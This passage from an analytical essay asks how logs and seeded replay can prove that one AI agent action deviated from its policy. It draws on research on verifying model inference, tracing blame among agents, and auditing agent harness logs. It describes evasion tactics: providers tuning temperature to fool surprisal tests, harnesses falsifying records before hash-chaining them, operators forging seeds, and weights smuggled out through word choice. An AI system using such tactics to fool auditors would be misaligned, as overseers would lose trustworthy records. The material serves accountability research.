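These arguments concern civil cases and give little support to convicting a random prisoner, since punishing an innocent man is much worse than making a company pay part of the damages it doesn't owe.

### Who bears the sanction when the accused is software

A sanction against an AI agent may affect the agent, the developer who trained its model, and the operator who instructed and deployed it. The sanction might restrict or retrain the agent, require the developer to pay damages, or stop the operator from using the agent.

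The incentive argument can apply to the agent even if it doesn't understand or fear punishment. Many developers train agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to make choices that earn higher scores. A penalty for deviating lowers the score for deviating, but a penalty imposed regardless of what the agent does lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change which choices score best. If the agent's model no longer changes and the agent has no information about penalties, penalties can't influence its choices, though suspending the agent would still stop it from placing orders.

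Whether a fine gives the developer or the operator an incentive to prevent a deviation depends on which of them could have prevented it. Suppose the model has a fault that raises the share of orders going to X to 20 per cent, and that only the developer can find and fix it. Fixing it lowers the chance of reaching the threshold of 38 from 0.67 to 0.00009, so a fine on the developer gives a strong incentive. A fine on the operator gives almost none, because the chance of a fine is 0.67 however carefully the operator writes the instructions. The operator could respond only by using another developer's model or giving up the agent. If the operator's instructions caused the deviation, a fine would work only on the operator.

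The same log can therefore be strong evidence about the agent but very poor evidence about the operator who pays the fine. It records what the agent ordered, but not whether the operator told it to favour X or failed to check its work. An accuser who fined the operator because most operators of deviating agents had given bad instructions would be accusing a person based on their membership in a group.

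Wasserman's argument gives the agent itself little protection unless it can make choices that deserve respect. Copies of one model with the same instructions and inputs are equally likely to act in any given way, so using one copy's behaviour to predict another's is not insulting. But a small business has a reasonable complaint if it loses access to its agent because most other businesses misused theirs. Its owners made their own decisions about the agent, and a sanction based on what other businesses did ignores those decisions. The owners can also appeal to a right to security, since they should be able to avoid punishment by using the agent properly.

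Nesson's argument is about the public, so it applies whether or not the accused is a person, but it may depend on the kind of sanction. People accept recalling a batch of pacemakers when too many of them fail, because a recall doesn't blame any particular device. They might accept suspending a group of agents for the same reason but still object to fining each agent's operator.

Other suppliers may lose business because of a faulty agent, and Ross's argument applies to them whatever the agent's moral status. The log contains 18 more orders to X than the policy would produce on average, so a court could order compensation for about 18 lost orders without deciding which of the 38 were deviations. If the court needed to identify the deviations and nobody had kept the information, Ross's point about bus trackers would be a reason to make the developer or the operator bear the loss, depending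 on which could reasonably have recorded how the agent made each choice.

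## Records that tie a deviation to one agent and one action

An agent that chooses at random usually gets its random numbers from a seed, a starting value from which software generates the same sequence every time. Suppose the purchasing agent draws a number between 0 and 1 for each order and picks supplier X if the number is below 0.1. If somebody kept the seed, an accuser can regenerate the number behind any order to X. If it was 0.04, the policy chose X, but if it was 0.62, the policy would have chosen another supplier, so something else sent the order to X. A log that lists only where the orders went isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

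### Replaying a language model

Language models are harder to replay because they may give different outputs even with the same seed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a total depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware and the number of other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers.

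Once one token differs, everything after it may differ too. The auditor in *DiFR* therefore doesn't generate a new reply. She runs a trusted copy of the model over the recorded text and checks each token separately, given the recorded tokens before it:

1. The model gives every possible next token a score.
2. The auditor uses the shared seed to regenerate the random noise that the provider should have added to each score.
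3. The token with the highest total is the one the provider should have chosen.
4. If the recorded token is a different one, the auditor measures how far its total falls short of the highest.

More than 98 per cent of an honest provider's tokens matched the auditor's. Where they didn't, the provider usually had only two or three plausible tokens to choose from.

Karvonen and colleagues report detection as an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from an altered model looks more suspicious than one from an honest model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For one Qwen model with 4-bit quantisation, the AUC was 0.9993 with 300 tokens per batch, but only 0.53 with one. The altered model usually picks the same token as the original, so a single token provides little evidence. They say that at the batch sizes they recommend, the test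 checks the batch as a whole rather than each sequence in it. Their best-known result therefore supports an accusation based on a whole log, but not one about a single action.

The seed still helps when auditing whole logs. A provider who knows that an auditor checks only average surprisal can adjust the temperature until the average is right. In the experiments, this reduced a surprisal test to near chance, but the seeded test kept working because it compares the actual tokens.

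### The 38 orders again

A fault that overrides the policy is much easier to trace to a single action than quantisation is. Suppose that replay disagrees with 2 per cent of the orders to X that the policy really chose, because of rounding. If the fault forced an order to X, replay will disagree 90 per cent of the time, since the policy would have picked X anyway in the other 10 per cent. For the 38 orders to X, one would expect these numbers:

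| Origin of the order | Replay agrees | Replay disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The fault forced it | 2.1 | 19.0 |
| The policy chose it | 16.6 | 0.3 |

A disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.02 = 45. The odds that the fault forced the order were 10 to 8, and a disagreement raises them to about 56 to 1, a probability of 0.98. Without replay, the probability was 0.56 for every order to X.

Replay would miss about two forced orders, but the policy would have sent those to X anyway, so no other supplier lost business because of them.

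Replay can also distinguish the faulty agent from one that gives X a 20 per cent chance every time, which a log of destinations cannot do. Both would produce about 20 disagreements in 200 orders. If the second agent picks X whenever the draw is below 0.2, all its disagreements will have draws between 0.1 and 0.2, while the faulty agent's will be spread between 0.1 and 1.

### The noise that remains

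The 2 per cent figure comes from language models, where it is an average over all tokens. The rate could be higher at a token where the model is choosing between suppliers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues study this noise in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) because a thief who controlled a server could smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in the model's choice of words. To catch the thief, a company has to know which tokens an uncompromised server could have produced.

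They describe the possibilities with a fixed-seed distribution. For a given seed and token,

P(token | seed) = the probability that an honest run with that seed picks the token.

Without rounding differences, one token would have probability 1 and all the others 0. In practice, about 2 per cent of tokens are "branching points", where rounding can change the choice. In the supplier example, a draw of 0.0999 would be a branching point if some honest machines calculated X's share as 0.0998 and others as 0.1001. A draw of 0.62 is too far from X's share for rounding to change the choice, so an order to X on that draw is much stronger evidence of a deviation than one on a draw just outside X's share.

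The researchers have to estimate this distribution, and the estimate is sometimes badly wrong. In tests on a Qwen model, it gave about 0.1 per cent of correctly chosen tokens the maximum suspicion score. If orders that the fault forced also got the maximum score whenever replay disagreed, that score would have a likelihood ratio of about 900, and the probability that the fault forced the order would be 0.999.

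Some innocent disagreements come from different settings rather than rounding. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services running the same Llama model, asking each always to choose the most probable token so that no seed was needed. Two diverged from the reference, apparently partly because they used an older chat template with an older system prompt. As with API-TAIL's tests of endpoints, the auditor has to know which settings the honest party was allowed to use.

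She also needs the model's weights. If the developer keeps them secret, only the developer can replay the agent, which is awkward when the developer may be to blame.

### Whether the action caused the harm

Replaying an action with the seed can show that it departed from the policy, but not that it caused any harm. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for tracing harm in groups of agents. Each agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key and cites the messages it is acting on, and a shared record stores them so that later changes are detectable. When something goes wrong, the system looks for actions whose effects reached the outcome. It then reruns the incident without a suspected cause and checks whether the risk of harm falls by at least a set amount.

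If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, removing only one does not prevent it. The system then removes both together and assigns each a responsibility of 1/2.

This depends on three assumptions. The first is that the system is exactly repeatable, with fixed models and a seeded environment. The second is that the agents influence one another only through recorded messages. The third is that nobody has stolen a signing key, since otherwise a signature wouldn't show who acted.

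The system reports a suspected cause only if removing it lowers the risk. It may therefore miss a real cause, but under these assumptions it won't name a false one. Models that run on another company's servers usually don't produce exactly the same output when rerun. For these, the system replays the incident many times, estimates how much the risk fell, and reports how closely the replayed actions matched the recorded ones. Du and Chen call this statistical corroboration. It limits false reports to a chosen error rate but doesn't rule them out.

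An agent can also cause harm without being at fault. Another agent could adopt the rule "do something harmful whenever the purchasing agent sends an order, and otherwise behave". The order would then be a cause of the harm, even though the purchasing agent had followed its own policy. Du and Chen simulated 600 attacks of this general kind. The innocent agent was a full cause every time, but the system never marked it culpable, because that also requires the agent's own signed conduct to break a registered duty.

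For an agent with a random policy, whether one order can break that duty depends on how the duty is worded. One order can't break a duty to send 10 per cent of orders to X, but it can break a duty to follow the policy's choice for the recorded seed. Without the seed, the signed record would show who placed the order and what followed from it, but not whether placing it was a deviation.

The evidence for *Audita* comes from simulated robot incidents and language models solving school maths problems. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the system blamed no one, while language models asked to judge the same accidents always named someone, even though they could answer "none". But on existing logs that nobody could replay, a simplified version named the right agent only 41 per cent of the time, no better than the language models.

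### Who wrote the record

A signature shows who signed a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true. This matters because an agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

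They then made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence. The harness protected its record with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so later changes can be detected. The chain passed inspection all 28 times because the harness had falsified the entries before adding them to the chain.

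Records can also be wrong without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 records lacked calls that the model had made, either for this reason or for one other. An accuser who scored such a record would be scoring an incomplete account of what the agent did.

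Careful reading misses many alterations to the records. Language models that read them could usually identify what had gone wrong in a run, but the model that best told altered records from unaltered ones detected only 49 per cent of the researchers' alterations and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the unaltered records.

Comparing the log with a second record works much better. Dai and colleagues had separate software record the messages between harness and model, the programs that started and the files that changed. They fixed the comparison rules in advance, then tested them on new runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The tests covered only five harnesses and short programming tasks.

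The second record can also show that the agent isn't to blame. In another experiment, the harness changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before the model saw it. The model was misled and repeated the false result in its messages. The log of programs showed that the result had been changed in all 11 runs where the software test failed.

Seeds need the same protection, so someone other than the operator has to choose the seed, or record it before the agent starts work. Otherwise, an operator who wanted to hide the purchasing fault could replace the draw behind each forced order with a number below 0.1, and all 38 orders to X would pass replay. The draws would look as suspicious as the orders did, because an honest record of 200 draws has only about a 9 in 100,000 chance of containing 38 or more below 0.1. But the accuser still couldn't tell which draws were false, and could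 only make an accusation based on the whole log.

### Replay and the three tests

With a trustworthy seed, an accusation about one order passes the sensitivity test even with the order's destination held fixed. Suppose the policy had chosen X itself. The log would look the same, but replay would also give X, so the chance that the accuser would still make the charge falls from 1 to about 0.02, compared with 0.2 for the witness who saw the bus. The same holds if the policy gives X only one order in 1,000, so the accuser no longer needs a reason to treat rare and ordinary orders differently.

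Normic support depends on how far apart the replay and the record are. If a draw was close to the 0.1 cutoff, an innocent disagreement needs no special explanation, because rounding can easily tip the draw either way. If the draw was 0.62 and the agent followed its policy, something must have gone wrong, such as a false seed or the wrong template. On a system that repeats exactly, every disagreement needs that kind of explanation. Making replay more exact therefore adds normic support because it rules out chance, whereas improving the recording software removed the approximate normic support of a long log.

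Replay also deals with the most obvious relevant alternative, that the order was an ordinary draw from the policy. The remaining explanations are rounding, a wrong setting or a false record, and the accuser can investigate each. Rounding can't be dismissed in a long log. Of 20,000 decisions, the policy would send nearly 1,800 to X, and replay would fail to reproduce about 36 of those. The accuser could replay a doubtful order on several machines. If it fell at a branching point, some replays would probably send it to X and others wouldn't.

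### Whether replay is just another statistic

Someone who distrusts statistics could object that replay has an error rate too. About 98 per cent of the orders that fail replay are deviations, so accusing an agent because its order failed looks like accusing a prisoner because 99 per cent of those in the yard attacked the guard.

The objection is right that replay relies on statistics, and it also depends on prior odds. If the fault forced only one decision in 10,000, a failed replay would raise the probability that it forced a given order to X from about 0.1 per cent to only about 4 per cent. Nearly all the failed replays would then be of orders the fault hadn't forced, and the accuser would need a more exact replay.

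But the prisoner would have been in the yard even if he hadn't attacked, whereas an order usually fails replay only if something other than the policy chose it. Replay clears about half of the 38 orders, while knowing only what share of them the fault forced clears none. The witness is sometimes wrong too, but she would probably have testified differently if the bus had been red. Anyone who prefers her testimony to the fleet figures for that reason should also accept replay. Someone who cares only about accuracy will also prefer replay to the share of forced orders, because replay is wrong less often.

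### Grounds for inquiry and grounds for sanction

A suspicious log can justify a replay even when it can't justify a penalty, because a mistaken replay does much less harm. Replaying an honest agent's orders wastes a little computing time, while suspending the agent could seriously harm a business.

Universities face the same choice with software that estimates whether an AI wrote a student's essay. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a post by Do for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, argues that a detector's score can justify "a closer look, never a verdict". Do, who runs an education technology company, wants universities to rely on drafts, version histories and students' ability to explain their work.

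Many detectors treat predictable writing as a sign of AI, which counts against people who write carefully in a second language. In one test that Do describes, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Another study found no false alarms among 160 student assignments. Vanderbilt University calculated that even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it had checked in a year, and stopped using the detector.

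Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that universities shouldn't use AI detectors at all, even to start an investigation. They say that a score can't meet the balance of probabilities, the standard of proof in misconduct cases, because outside a test nobody knows who wrote the text. They also warn that investigators who already suspect a student will find confirmation in ordinary features of the writing. Running several detectors doesn't help, since they may all share the same flaws.

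The purchasing agent's accuser can write down the policy an honest agent would follow, which nobody can do for an honest student. With a long enough log, she may therefore be able to show without a replay that the agent deviated. But Bassett and colleagues' warning about shared flaws also applies to her. If she has the wrong template or system prompt, her likelihood calculation and her replay can both go wrong, so their agreement would not show that the agent deviated.

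If her settings are right, replay can correct most of the mistakes from a first screening. If one agent in 1,000 has the fault, the threshold of 38 orders to X flags about 67 faulty agents and nine compliant ones per 100,000. In a log with 38 orders to X, replay should differ from about 19 of them if the agent is faulty, but from fewer than one on average if it is compliant. If rounding affects each order independently, a compliant agent would have five or more mismatches in only about one in 1,000 such logs. She can therefore clear the nine compliant agents before anyone suspends them.

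If nobody kept the seeds, she can't run that check on past orders. She can still require the agent's owner to have an outside party record the seeds from now on, and then replay the next 200 orders.
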